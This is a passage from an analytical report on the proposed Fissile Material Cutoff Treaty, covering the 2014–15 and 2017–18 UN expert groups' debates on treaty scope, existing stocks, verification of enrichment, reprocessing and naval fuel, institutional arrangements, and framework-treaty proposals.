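The concern is more serious for neptunium. According to Podvig, its properties that matter to a weapon designer are fairly close to those of HEU, and the United States has declassified the fact that neptunium-237 can be used in a nuclear explosive. Americium gives off a lot of heat, although an American study in the 1990s concluded that designers could overcome this. Podvig cites an estimate of about one tonne of separated americium worldwide, and thinks the amount of neptunium is probably similar. Both amounts are small compared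 with the stocks of HEU and plutonium, but too large for negotiators to dismiss.

Many of the experts were content to let negotiators, or a later treaty body, add neptunium if developments justified it; the IAEA already monitors neptunium through voluntary reporting. The experts disagreed about americium, with some wanting to treat it the same way and others preferring to omit it for now. Many also wanted a quick procedure for updating technical definitions, so that covering a new weapon material would not require the full process of amending the treaty. Some doubted that the science would advance fast enough to make such a procedure necessary.

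Most experts wanted to exclude tritium because it is not fissile, while a few wanted negotiators to consider it because many nuclear weapons depend on it. Tritium decays within years rather than millennia, so weapon-makers have to keep replacing it. A ban on producing it would therefore gradually weaken existing arsenals, unlike a ban on producing HEU and plutonium. This would make it a much more ambitious disarmament measure, and Israel would have a particular reason to oppose it if its reactor is indeed making tritium.

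### Existing stocks, divided by use

The group addressed the old dispute over existing stocks by sorting the material by purpose and discussing each category separately. A few experts thought this was premature. Others thought it was unnecessary because they believed the 1993 resolution and the Shannon mandate excluded past production.

Material produced for weapons was the hardest category. Some experts wanted the treaty to cover all or part of it, except what was inside weapons. A few wanted states to declare the material inside weapons too, without inspection. Others said inspectors could not tell material in weapons from other material in classified form, and that security and non-proliferation commitments ruled out effective verification.

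A compromise that exempted only warheads could affect states differently, because they do not all store their weapons in the same way. Podvig notes that Pakistan appears to keep at least some of its weapons as components, ready for quick assembly, whereas almost half of the fissile material in the United States is in stored components. Negotiators would have to decide whether a warhead stored as components counts as a warhead, and their decision could determine how much of Pakistan's arsenal the treaty covered.

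Excess material is material that a state has decided it no longer needs for weapons. Many experts argued that once a state assigned such material to civilian or naval use, it should declare the transfer, and the treaty should make the transfer irreversible. A few warned that this would discourage states from declaring anything excess. Others disliked the concept because calling some weapons material "excess" could imply that the rest was legitimate.

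Voluntary declarations can remove large amounts of material from weapons use, but a state can reverse them. Russia declared 500 tonnes of weapons HEU excess and diluted all of it over almost 20 years under an agreement with the United States. But the United States withdrew 10 tonnes of its own HEU from IAEA safeguards and transferred it to its naval fuel reserve, which it was free to do because it had offered the material voluntarily. An irreversible treaty obligation would have prevented that, although a state could still decide how much material to declare excess.

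Some experts wanted states to declare all existing naval material and to develop ways of checking that it never went into weapons, while others thought it lay outside the treaty. The United States has set aside about 152 tonnes of HEU for naval fuel. Podvig estimated in 2016 that the four countries that use HEU in naval reactors consume about 3.2 tonnes a year in total, so the American reserve would supply all four for more than 45 years. A treaty that controlled only new naval fuel would leave a very large stock of potential weapons material unchecked.

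Civilian stocks were the easiest to justify including. Many experts wanted to verify them because a state could divert them to weapons, but those who opposed covering past production opposed this too. Podvig thought including them should be uncontroversial, since most countries already manage civilian and military material separately. Leaving them out would also force inspectors to distinguish plutonium separated before the treaty from identical plutonium separated after it.

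This category may matter most to Pakistan, which worries about the plutonium that India has separated from power-reactor fuel and keeps outside safeguards. Podvig argued that India could place this stock under the treaty, because the treaty would remove its main reason for keeping the plutonium outside safeguards, which is to produce new weapons material. That would answer part of Pakistan's complaint without opening anyone's warheads to inspection, but only if the definition of fissile material included reactor-grade plutonium. The weapons-grade definition would exclude India's stock, so negotiators could lose this possible bargain with Pakistan if they accepted that threshold to satisfy someone else.

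The experts also debated whether states could say how much fissile material they had. Some argued that governments with unsafeguarded plants might be unable to account accurately for decades of production, and that honest errors could lead to accusations of cheating. Others thought declarations would build trust and provide a baseline for later reductions, even if nobody could fully verify them. The United States and the United Kingdom have published detailed accounts of their military HEU and plutonium, so at least some nuclear-armed states can make such declarations.

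### Whether positions on stocks form a spectrum

Golberg considered this work one of the group's most significant results. According to the United Nations record, she told the First Committee that the experts' positions fell along a spectrum and that earlier discussions had tended to "misrepresent the range of perspectives on the matter as being polarized".

The group's report describes several positions between covering only future production and reducing or eliminating old stocks. Some experts wanted to prevent any increase in the material assigned to weapons by banning states from diverting it from other uses or acquiring it abroad. Others suggested dealing with reductions in an additional protocol or through voluntary measures alongside the treaty. Most of those who wanted the treaty to cover past production accepted that including every category of it might not be viable.

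Governments had proposed many of these options before the group met. Podvig's survey of government proposals includes a 2006 Canadian paper on ways of dealing with stocks and a 2010 Brazilian one that would have exempted only material inside nuclear weapons. The group's contribution was to get officials from six nuclear-armed states to go through the options together, which the Conference had not managed in formal negotiations.

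Governments are not spread evenly across this range of proposals, though. Podvig wrote in 2016 that most nuclear-weapon states supported leaving existing stocks out entirely, and in a companion paper he called stocks "one of the most divisive issues" in the discussions. The non-aligned members of the NPT were still calling in 2023 for the elimination of all past production and existing stockpiles, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. The states that own most of the material are therefore clustered at one end. The report does not name the experts behind each view, so readers cannot tell whether any of those states had moved. Golberg describes the options accurately but makes the political disagreement sound easier to bridge than the evidence suggests.

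A better reason to think the two sides could agree is that even a treaty limited to future production would need a system for tracking new civilian and naval material in nuclear-armed states. Once that system existed, as Podvig observes, a state could submit any amount of its older material to it, and the treaty would prevent that material from returning to weapons. Supporters of disarmament would gain a mechanism they could use later, and nuclear-armed states would not have to promise reductions at the outset. Those states could also decline to submit anything, so this might not satisfy Egypt or Pakistan.

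The group concluded unanimously that states' differing views should not prevent negotiations from starting. This was easier to agree on because Pakistan was not a member.

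## How would compliance be checked, according to the 2014–15 group?

Inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban on producing fissile material "for nuclear weapons" as it stands, because enrichment and reprocessing plants work the same way whatever their owners plan to do with the product. Podvig, who had advised the 2014–15 expert group, therefore restated the ban in 2016 as a rule that inspectors could check. Under his rule, once the treaty takes effect, a state must place all the fissile material it produces or acquires from any source under verification, and must not produce or acquire any outside that system. The material stays under verification until the state has consumed, irradiated or diluted it so that it no longer counts as fissile.

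Under this rule, inspectors would not have to prove that anyone was planning a bomb. A hundred kilograms of undeclared new HEU would break the treaty even if the state meant it for a research reactor. The rule also covers imports, so a member could not avoid the ban by buying material abroad. Podvig acknowledged that a member could still pass old material that the treaty did not cover to a state that had not joined, and that inspectors would have no way to detect the transfer.

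Under the rule, inspectors have to monitor the plants that can produce fissile material, follow the material "downstream" through storage, fuel manufacture and use, and look for plants that the state has not declared. Podvig called this part of an "emerging consensus", which is fair for the first two tasks. The group's report, published by the UN General Assembly, shows that many experts wanted tools to find undeclared plants, but a few thought inspectors should deal only with declared ones. That limit would leave states an obvious way to cheat, by producing the material at an undeclared plant.

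### How much of the fuel cycle to inspect

The experts discussed three approaches. They compared costs only in general terms and gave no figures.

| Approach | Facilities covered | Assurance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and sites that handle their product | Good for declared fissile material; some experts thought it too narrow | Lowest |
| Comprehensive | Most or all of the fuel cycle, including uranium processing, power reactors and spent fuel | Highest, though some experts saw little risk in the extra material | Highest |
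| Hybrid | The parts of the fuel cycle most attractive to a cheat | Depends on which parts negotiators choose | Probably in between |

Supporters of the focused approach also wanted some measures to detect undeclared production. They argued that inspectors should concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing because those steps matter most.

The technical evidence suggests that this would not be quite enough. In the paper he first drafted for the group, Podvig explained that established procedures for centrifuge enrichment plants can reliably detect secret production of HEU. But they do not guarantee that inspectors will notice if a plant uses undeclared natural uranium to make extra low-enriched uranium as feed for a secret plant. To prevent this, inspectors would need to know roughly how much natural uranium was entering the system, so they would have to look at stages before enrichment.

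Reprocessing poses a similar problem. To tell whether any plutonium has gone missing, inspectors need to know how much was in the spent fuel when it arrived, even if the treaty's definition of fissile material excludes spent fuel. Podvig thought monitoring this fuel would be fairly cheap and easy. A hybrid approach therefore looks more sensible than either of the others, if it covers uranium feed and spent fuel but does not treat every power reactor like a weapons plant.

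IAEA practice also shows the limits of checking only what states declare. The agency concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has accepted both comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. For countries with comprehensive safeguards alone, it draws that conclusion only about declared material. The experts disagreed about whether the cutoff treaty should require the Protocol or something like it.

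### How much missing material should count

IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for one bomb, in time for others to react. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU. It chose these figures with a country's first weapon in mind. *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (Podvig, Shea and Fedchenko, 2017) considers what would happen if inspectors applied the same standard in countries that already have arsenals.

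The 8-kilogram standard is too loose for those countries in one respect, because a modern weapon probably needs only 3 or 4 kilograms of plutonium. It is also too strict, because 8 kilograms is little compared with a large stockpile. That amount is 1.6 per cent of Pakistan's estimated plutonium for weapons, but less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of Russia's.

Large reprocessing plants may be unable to meet the standard anyway. If a plant separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. At Britain's THORP plant in 2005, a broken pipe leaked material containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for about eight months.

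Podvig suggested borrowing a test from US–Russian arms control, under which a treaty passes if inspectors would catch any violation large enough to threaten other members' security in time for those members to respond. In the same volume, Thomas Shea, a former IAEA official, proposed a similar but numerical standard for a broader disarmament treaty. The detection goal would be one significant quantity for every ten weapons left in a state's arsenal. This would mean 160 kilograms of plutonium for a state with 200 weapons and would match the IAEA's present standard for a state with ten.

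The political objection is that nuclear-armed states would get easier inspections than everyone else under a treaty that is supposed to impose equal obligations. The practical objection is that a goal based on the size of a state's stocks requires the state to reveal them, which few nuclear-armed states are willing to do. Podvig's answer was to set one modest standard for all states, which those under full IAEA safeguards would automatically meet, and to tighten it as stocks shrank. States would still be treated unequally in practice, but this seems better than promising to detect every loss of 8 kilograms at plants where inspectors cannot measure that accurately.

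### What inspectors would have to work with

Each state would first declare its production plants, describe their design and operating status, and then report any later production or construction. Podvig thought states might list even converted and dismantled plants, so that inspectors could decide which needed regular visits and which needed only an occasional check.

Inspectors would rely mainly on material accounting at declared plants, comparing the operator's records with their own measurements of what enters, leaves and remains. Most of the experts considered the IAEA's methods highly relevant, though others thought them inappropriate for this treaty.

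Environmental sampling can reveal activity missing from the records. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloth and analyse the particles collected, which can show what a plant has made and sometimes when. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, in March 1990. Particles from the site showed that it had done so in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and possibly in early 1992.

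Some experts doubted that sampling would work as well in countries with a long history of weapons production, where old particles could cause false alarms. Vitaly Fedchenko, a specialist in nuclear forensics who wrote the third paper in the 2017 volume, thought inspectors could manage this by first recording the particles already present at each plant and then looking for changes. He added that the nuclear-armed states, except India, Pakistan and North Korea, had stopped making HEU at least 20 years earlier, which makes their old particles easier to date. Russia is also an exception, since Podvig reported that it resumed HEU production in 2012 to supply civilian reactors. Sampling may therefore be least reliable in some of the countries where a cutoff would change the most.

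Two other methods are meant to protect secrets. Under "managed access", inspectors enter a sensitive site on terms that let the host hide certain equipment or information. In a "black box" check, they stay out of the sensitive area and measure only what goes in and what comes out. Many experts said a state that refused access would still have to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. Others warned that classified information could make this difficult.

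Most of the group also wanted non-routine inspections, including "challenge" inspections of sites suspected of secret production. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a procedure for challenge inspections. Some experts would let only member states demand certain non-routine inspections, while others would also give the verification body a role.

Challenge inspections work only if inspectors know where to look. Podvig wrote that undeclared centrifuge plants are "virtually impossible to detect", although secret reprocessing is easier to find. Inspectors would probably depend heavily on intelligence from governments. This has worked before, at least in part. According to Shea, more than ten countries gave the IAEA information when it was investigating possible military work in Iran. But accusations would then often come from rival states, which helps explain why the group wanted protections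 against frivolous or abusive ones.

### A hard case: new fuel for a submarine

Naval fuel is a difficult case for almost all of these tools, because the permitted HEU could also go into a bomb and navies keep the design of their fuel secret. If a state made 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent after the treaty took effect, that uranium would contain 930 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 37 significant quantities.

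Inspectors would be able to see the most at enrichment plants. Podvig did not expect the treaty to exempt the production process there, even for military material, so inspectors could check the plant's design, measure the uranium going in and coming out, and take swipe samples. But the state might want to keep the exact enrichment level secret.

The main risk at this stage is that the operator secretly makes a second batch alongside the permitted one. Fedchenko argued that swipe samples would very probably reveal it if its enrichment differed even slightly. If the enrichment matched, the operator would still need an undeclared source of uranium, which would probably contain different trace impurities. The secret centrifuges would also need the same arrangement as the declared ones to produce the same mix of isotopes. Podvig was less confident, noting that dating works only on particles that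 are at least several years old, so secret production could be hard to detect reliably at a plant that makes HEU from time to time. Fedchenko's case is stronger if inspectors can analyse the isotopes in detail, but a navy might object to that analysis.

**Fuel manufacture.** The HEU then goes to a factory that turns it into reactor fuel. Inspectors might have to treat the factory as a black box. They record 1,000 kilograms going in, and the operator reports 950 kilograms in finished fuel and 50 in scrap. Inspectors can weigh and analyse the scrap, but they may not be allowed to measure the fuel precisely, because its composition and quantity could reveal something about the reactor.

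Assurance starts to fail here. If the fuel really contains only 900 kilograms, the declared figures still add up, but 50 kilograms of HEU is missing. The missing material contains 46.5 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly two significant quantities.

An instrument with an "information barrier" could narrow the gap by measuring a sealed object but displaying only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the object contains more than a certain amount of fissile material. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such instruments for weapons material in the Trilateral Initiative, which ended in 2002. American and Russian specialists later built and tested a prototype for plutonium.

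Both sides have to trust such an instrument, which Shea described as hard to arrange. Russian security officials could take 18 months to examine a piece of IAEA equipment. Once they had approved it, the IAEA could not reopen it without voiding the approval, so the agency could no longer be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment. The three parties' solution was to design the equipment together, watch its manufacture and pick units at random for separate testing. Even a trusted instrument might miss a small shortfall in naval fuel if it showed only that each container was above a minimum.

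If the navy consented, inspectors could follow sealed containers of fuel to the shipyard and perhaps confirm that workers had loaded the fuel into a reactor. After that, they could do little until the submarine came back for refuelling or retirement, since no navy is likely to let them monitor a submarine on patrol.

Under a definition that covers only unirradiated material, verification could end once the reactor had irradiated the fuel. Inspectors might then have no later chance to discover errors in the factory's figures. A broader definition would keep the spent fuel under verification. If the state later reprocessed it to recover HEU, that HEU should count as new production and return to verification.

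A state could also exploit naval fuel without cheating. If the treaty did not cover existing naval stocks, the state could move old HEU from its naval reserve into weapons and fuel its submarines with new HEU. Its weapons stock would grow even if inspectors accounted for every gram of the new material.

Podvig saw no reason why inspectors could not verify naval fuel effectively, but said that nobody had yet developed the procedures. He suggested that a separate protocol could set common rules for every navy or let each state negotiate its own. Some of the group's experts suggested starting from Article 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement. But *Safeguarding the Military Naval Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Philippe, 2014) explained that this article lets a state without nuclear weapons remove naval material from safeguards, with the approval of the IAEA's board. It is a poor model for a treaty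 meant to track such material, unless negotiators add a way to check the material after removal.

A more reliable solution would be to stop using HEU in submarines. France already uses low-enriched fuel, and China probably does too. *The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposed ruling out HEU for future nuclear-powered warships in NPT countries without nuclear weapons. Countries that already use HEU are a harder problem for the cutoff treaty. American and British submarines run on uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent, so even a treaty limited to weapons-grade material would have to deal with any new fuel made for them.

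### Who would run the system

The experts agreed that the treaty needed a conference of its members, some kind of executive council and a secretariat, but they disagreed on whether these should belong to the IAEA.

Supporters of using the IAEA pointed to its inspectors, laboratories and long experience, and wanted to avoid a second inspectorate doing the same work. Others preferred a new organisation because the treaty would have a different purpose and perhaps different members, and because the IAEA had little experience in the plants that most needed inspecting. At the UNIDIR meeting that led to the 2017 volume, one participant objected that a separate body would do most of its work in nuclear-armed states, which might come to dominate it. One compromise in the group's report was a separate council for the treaty within the IAEA. This would keep the agency's expertise without giving its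 existing board the final say, and it looks like the most practical option.

In discussing entry into force, the experts had to weigh the risk that the treaty would never take effect against the risk that it would do so without the states that mattered. If any 60 ratifications were enough, the treaty could start with 60 countries that had already given up nuclear weapons. Many experts therefore wanted to require ratification by a specified number of states with unsafeguarded plants. Others preferred to require it from a number of countries that can enrich or reprocess, or to combine the two criteria. Some feared that a special category for nuclear-armed states would give them an unintended legal status.

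If the treaty could take effect only after every state with unsafeguarded plants had ratified it, Pakistan could block it again even after negotiations had succeeded. If only some of those states had to ratify, Pakistan could stay out, and India might then refuse to stop production unless Pakistan did too.

The group accepted that members must have a right to withdraw from the treaty but wanted restrictive conditions, including advance notice. Material already under verification would remain subject to the commitments the state had made. A few experts thought the treaty should end for everyone if a country with unsafeguarded material left. Others called this discriminatory, and it would also let one such country end the treaty by leaving. Many experts wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, some suggested a fixed term such as 25 years, and some worried that a permanent treaty would reduce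 the pressure for further disarmament.

Many experts favoured consultation before any formal finding that a state had broken the treaty. They agreed that member states should have the main role in judging such cases. Serious cases usually go to the UN Security Council, but its five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, can veto action against themselves.

The experts discussed sending cases to the General Assembly, which has no veto but cannot impose binding sanctions. Some suggested that the treaty include its own penalties, such as suspending a violator from the treaty's decision-making bodies. A permanent member of the Security Council could probably tolerate such penalties. The real protection for the treaty's other members would be early warning, which would let them respond in their own ways. Early warning depends on how much the inspectors can detect.

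### What the group could not finish

Golberg, the group's chair, told the First Committee in October 2015 that on the verification problems the group "probably had too little time, or was insufficiently specialized", according to the United Nations record. She recommended more study before or during negotiations. She also hoped that a new American-led partnership on disarmament verification would take up some of the problems, because inspectors face many of the same difficulties when they check the dismantling of weapons.

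This is a significant admission from someone otherwise keen to stress the group's success. In eight weeks of meetings, diplomats could list the possible tools, but they could not test an instrument or design an inspection of a fuel factory.

UNIDIR took up some of the unfinished work in a series of meetings in Geneva in 2016. *FM(C)T Meeting Series* (Mian, Podvig and Schaper, 2016) says the aim was to examine the problems the group had identified and look for technical solutions. The first meeting covered the treaty's structure, future research and a possible ban on producing any weapon-usable material, even for civilian or naval use. Such a ban would remove the submarine problem, at least for new fuel, but would also require much more of governments.

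The second meeting, on 1 June, dealt with how states could declare their stocks in a way that others could verify. The agenda, UNIDIR's *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks* (2016), lists Podvig and Jeffrey Eberhardt, the American member of the expert group, as speakers. UNIDIR then developed a proposal to postpone some of the checks, published as *Deferred Verification*, and discussed it with experts from relevant countries at a workshop in November 2017. The experts took part in a personal capacity, so their governments had not endorsed the idea.

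Participants at the third meeting, on 29 November 2016, considered how one treaty could treat such unequal states fairly. Some wanted to replace fixed detection goals with the strongest assurance that technology allowed. That would avoid an argument over how many kilograms the system should be able to detect, but governments would find it harder to judge whether the system was good enough.

Physicists had also been making progress on instruments. Shea listed four candidate methods for checking classified objects, including a 2014 "zero-knowledge" technique that uses neutrons to compare an object with others without measuring its secret features. He judged none ready for immediate use. The researchers designed these methods for warheads, but similar comparisons might one day help check sealed naval fuel.

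More recently, researchers have looked for ways to reduce the need for inspection. Podvig's proposed treaty, which he also set out in a November 2024 discussion paper, would do this mainly by covering only weapons-grade material. *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 UNIDIR report by Tamara Patton and Podvig, considered "demonstrative verification" in arms control, disarmament and space security.

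Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine*, reported that in late 2025 South Korea became the third country without nuclear weapons to seek nuclear-powered submarines, after Australia and Brazil. He warned that the three programmes would exploit "critical weaknesses" in the NPT and its safeguards. The IAEA may therefore have to work out how to check naval fuel in these countries long before anyone negotiates a cutoff treaty.

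## What did the 2017–18 group add?

The 2017–18 preparatory group rearranged the options for a cutoff treaty more than it reduced them. Its 30-page report, the United Nations' *High-Level Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Expert Preparatory Group*, came out on 13 July 2018. The experts described it as a "plain-language menu of potential treaty elements". This menu is easier to turn into a treaty than the 2015 report's summary of a discussion, because a drafter can start from a possible provision.

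The new report covered the same subjects as the old one: scope, definitions, verification, and legal and institutional arrangements. Paul Meyer, the former Canadian ambassador, compared the two in *Talks to ban nuclear materials need a fresh start*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and found that the preferences had "changed little". The group reported that "no attempt was made to narrow this range of substantive options". Negotiators would therefore still have to decide whether to cover existing stocks, what counts as fissile material, how much of the fuel cycle to inspect and whether the IAEA should do the inspecting. In resolution 73/65, the UN General Assembly later treated the report as a supplement to the earlier one, to be read "in conjunction" with it.

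The group had some reason not to narrow the options on stocks. Pakistan was absent, and the Shannon mandate lets any delegation raise the subject, so a government could have revived any option the group dropped. This reasoning applies less to the technical questions. One of the four definitions of fissile material discussed in 2015 had no numbers and only a few supporters, and no government's security seemed to depend on it, so the group could have started shortening the list by dropping that definition.

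### Verification models and their costs

The group's main recommendation was that negotiations "begin without delay in the Conference on Disarmament", as the 2014–15 expert group had also recommended. Meyer called this "wishful thinking". The experts also concluded that "further work is needed to elaborate the various verification regime models" and to find out how they might work in practice. They thought it would be useful to assess what resources the different verification and institutional models would need.

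Unsurprisingly, the second group passed these problems on unsolved, since the first had not solved them in twice the time.

Cost estimates could still help, because several of the arguments in 2015, including the one over the broadest definition of fissile material, were about cost, and neither side had figures. To produce estimates, a research team would have to list the plants each model covered, decide how often inspectors would visit them, and add up the cost of staff, instruments and laboratory work. The estimates would show whether cost was the real reason for the objection to a broad definition, but they would not settle what to do about existing stocks. UNIDIR or a few interested governments could commission such a study without asking the Conference.

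### A framework treaty with later protocols

The report also listed the option of bringing a framework or "umbrella" treaty into force first, "with two or more protocols to be negotiated subsequently", perhaps to a fixed timetable. This would let governments put off the hardest question. A protocol is a separate agreement attached to a treaty, and the treaty's members may or may not have to join it. Some experts in the first group had wanted a protocol only for reducing stocks, but under the framework model, protocols would contain most of the treaty's obligations.

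The idea of a framework treaty was older than either group. Mian (2000) proposed a framework convention that would commit its parties to eliminate nuclear weapons and all the fissile material usable in them, in overlapping stages with negotiated targets. Brazil presented a framework model to the Conference in June 2010. On 15 February 2018, Marcelo Câmara of Brazil's foreign ministry and Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton University, explained an updated version at the preparatory group's open consultation in New York. The group, which included an expert from Brazil, listed the idea as a possibility in its report less than four months later.

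*Proposal for a Framework Agreement Structure of a Treaty on Fissile Material* (Câmara and Mian, 2018) divides the obligations among an umbrella treaty and two protocols. The names "production protocol" and "stocks protocol" in this table are descriptive.

| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Umbrella treaty | Objectives, definitions, rules on entry into force and amendment, a schedule for negotiating the protocols, yearly reports on each state's stocks |
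| Production protocol | A ban on new production for weapons, with safeguards on all new production and on existing civilian and excess material |
| Stocks protocol | Safeguards on material from dismantled warheads and from those awaiting dismantlement |

Câmara argued that this would let governments that disagreed on scope start negotiating, because each would know from the outset that the treaty would address both future production and existing stocks. He pointed to the climate agreements: a framework convention adopted in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. By February 2018, the convention had 197 parties, Kyoto had 192, and 174 states had ratified the Paris Agreement.

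The climate example also shows the weakness of the model. The United States joined the 1992 convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. A nuclear-armed state could join the umbrella treaty and refuse the stocks protocol. It could even refuse the production protocol and, because the umbrella treaty in this version does not itself ban production, Pakistan could belong to the treaty and keep making plutonium for weapons.

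The model is attractive to states that want to leave existing stocks out, because they could stop production without promising to give up anything they had already made for weapons. But the umbrella treaty would also require them to report their stocks every year, perhaps going back to the date when they stopped producing for weapons. Most nuclear-armed states have not published such figures. The production protocol would also cover some existing material, although not the material in weapons programmes. Negotiators could move the reporting requirement into the stocks protocol to win over the more secretive governments, but then supporters of disarmament would get less at the start.

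Those supporters have a good reason to distrust a promise of later talks. Podvig explains that critics of a production-only treaty compare it to the NPT, under which the five nuclear-weapon states committed to pursue disarmament negotiations but left other countries with little influence over them. A timetable might not help. In 2000 the NPT's members agreed to start negotiating the cutoff treaty and try to finish within five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT) Fact Sheet* (2023). No negotiations took place in those five years.

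A stricter design would keep the production protocol from taking effect until governments had also agreed on the stocks protocol. That would give supporters of disarmament leverage, but it would let any government that disliked the stocks protocol hold up the production ban. Podvig suggested a weaker alternative, a treaty that would restrict only future production but include a firm commitment to eliminate all fissile material usable in weapons. He conceded that this commitment would be hard to enforce. But it could be more specific than the NPT's disarmament clause, and it would bind India, Pakistan and Israel if they joined.

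The stocks protocol would require less than Mian had wanted in 2000. States would declare material from dismantled warheads and warheads awaiting dismantlement as excess and place it under safeguards. They would do the same with material from any future disarmament agreement. This would shrink the military reserve to what current arsenals need, but states would still decide how large those arsenals should be.

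Podvig's account of earlier efforts suggests how difficult even this would be. The Trilateral Initiative ended without either the United States or Russia placing any excess material under IAEA checks. In a separate 2010 agreement, the two countries each undertook to eliminate 34 tonnes of plutonium from their weapons programmes, but Russia suspended its part in 2016. A multilateral protocol might make such a suspension more embarrassing, but it could not prevent one.

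### Would it satisfy Pakistan?

Pakistan would have to stop producing under the production protocol while it waited for the stocks protocol, which might never come. This looks like the treaty limited to future production that Pakistan has always refused, except that the production protocol would also cover existing civilian material. That coverage could matter more to Pakistan than anything governments postponed.

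Câmara and Mian compared stocks of different materials by converting them into "weapon-equivalents". They counted 3 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, 5 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium or 15 kilograms of HEU as enough for one weapon. On Podvig's estimates for 2023, Pakistan's 5 tonnes of HEU and half a tonne of plutonium for weapons come to about 500 weapon-equivalents. India's 0.7 tonnes of plutonium for weapons comes to about 230. But if India has 10 tonnes of plutonium from power reactors outside safeguards, that could add another 2,000.

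If India declared this plutonium civilian, the production protocol could therefore remove most of the potential Indian advantage that worries Pakistan. The proposal requires states to separate material meant for weapons from everything else, and India might put the disputed plutonium in the weapons category before joining. Negotiators could prevent this by classifying plutonium according to the reactor that made it. India would probably want something in return, such as a matching limit on Pakistan's HEU. Pakistan's complaint about nuclear trade would also remain.

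Câmara and Mian estimated that the production protocol would place under safeguards about half of the world's fissile material, measured in weapon-equivalents. Most of that half is civilian plutonium. At 5 kilograms per weapon, the roughly 420 tonnes of plutonium that is civilian or committed to non-military use accounts for 84,000 of the nearly 100,000 weapon-equivalents outside weapons programmes. The protocol would usefully make this material harder to turn into bombs, but it would hardly reduce the stocks already set aside for weapons.

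The framework model also does not postpone the important dispute over what counts as fissile material. Câmara and Mian put the definitions in the umbrella treaty, so governments would have to agree on them before they could postpone anything else. A weapons-grade definition would leave out India's power-reactor plutonium, which would remove Pakistan's best reason to accept the production protocol.

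### Hulan's verdict and Meyer's

Heidi Hulan, who chaired the preparatory group, thought that little preparation for negotiations remained. Ten days after the experts adopted their report, she told Arms Control Today by email that it "has been aptly described as 'two inches from a negotiating text'". Sanders-Zakre's *Fissile Material Report Points Toward Treaty* quotes her as saying that the group had "further distilled" the possible provisions, which made clear that there was "little more to be done on an FMCT other than to negotiate it". In UN Geneva's press release *High-Level Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Expert Preparatory Group*, she also described the preparatory work as "now complete".

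That last claim is hard to reconcile with her own group's call for more work on verification. Without that work, governments would have to choose between the models without knowing how they would operate or what they would cost. But negotiators could commission the studies once talks had begun, so the missing work was not a reason to delay.

In February 2019 Hulan told the Conference that the report had concluded that "nothing substantive stood in the way of negotiations", according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Discusses Revised Draft Programme of Work* (2019). This is true in the sense that governments can start talking before they agree, but it would be misleading to call the obstacle merely procedural, since Pakistan objects to the treaty's likely scope.

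Meyer thought the report deserved "a failing grade". He acknowledged that the menu had "some value", but asked what the exercise was for if the experts did not even try to bring governments' positions closer. He blamed underlying differences among states and their lack of incentive to compromise behind closed doors. He feared such groups gave an "illusion of progress".

Meyer is right about the result, but closed meetings are a weak explanation for it. Governments usually negotiate in private too, and they manage to compromise when they can trade concessions. The preparatory group had nothing to trade, and opening its meetings to the public would not have changed that. If Egypt's expert had given up on covering weapons stocks, for example, no nuclear-armed state would have owed Egypt anything in return.

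The researcher Podvig had already shown in 2016 how to do some of the narrowing that Meyer found lacking. He set out elements of the treaty on which he saw a consensus emerging, which he said helped to clarify "the nature of the compromises" still required. He could do this because he did not represent a government. In 2024 he wrote that the two groups had advanced understanding of national positions and of the difficulties of negotiating a treaty, a more modest judgement than Hulan's and a kinder one than Meyer's. That seems about right, although the first group probably deserves most of the credit.

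### Complete drafts that already existed

At least three complete draft treaties existed before the group first met, so it is possible to check how far the group was from a negotiating text. The United States presented one in May 2006, the International Panel on Fissile Materials published another in September 2009, and France submitted a third in April 2015.

The American draft was short and made nearly every choice that the expert groups would later leave open. It banned only new production, set the threshold for HEU at 20 per cent and let members check on one another by their own national means, with no international inspectors. It would take effect once the five NPT nuclear-weapon states had ratified it, and would last 15 years unless its members agreed to extend it. *The Fissile Materials Cutoff Treaty* (Asculai, 2007) describes how the United States had also proposed a mandate for the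 committee that would negotiate the treaty. The Conference had a text and a possible mandate but still did not start negotiations. According to Reaching Critical Will, many delegations thought the draft was far from the verifiable treaty they had asked for. The United States later withdrew it (BASIC, 2013).

France's draft treaty is dated 9 April 2015, one week after the 2014–15 expert group, which had a French member, adopted its report. French officials must have been working on the draft before the group finished. If one government could already write a full treaty in 2015, the lack of a sufficiently condensed list of treaty options did not keep other governments from negotiating.

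The International Panel on Fissile Materials' draft, *A Fissile Material (Cut-Off) Treaty* (2009), is the most useful for comparison because it explains each article. It has separate articles on verification, declarations, the treaty's organisation, compliance, withdrawal and protocols. Independent experts wrote it and did not need any government's approval. Arend Meerburg, a retired Dutch ambassador who worked on the draft, and the American physicist Frank von Hippel had also argued for a broad treaty in *Complete Cutoff*.

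Article II, on definitions, shows the choices involved in drafting such a text. It covers plutonium, enriched uranium, neptunium and americium, according to WISE's *Draft fissile materials cutoff pact*, an article from an anti-nuclear information service. Meerburg said that neptunium and americium "should have been added a long time ago". The article defines production as separating fissile material from irradiated nuclear material, or as enriching uranium to a level equivalent to 20 per cent uranium-235 or more.

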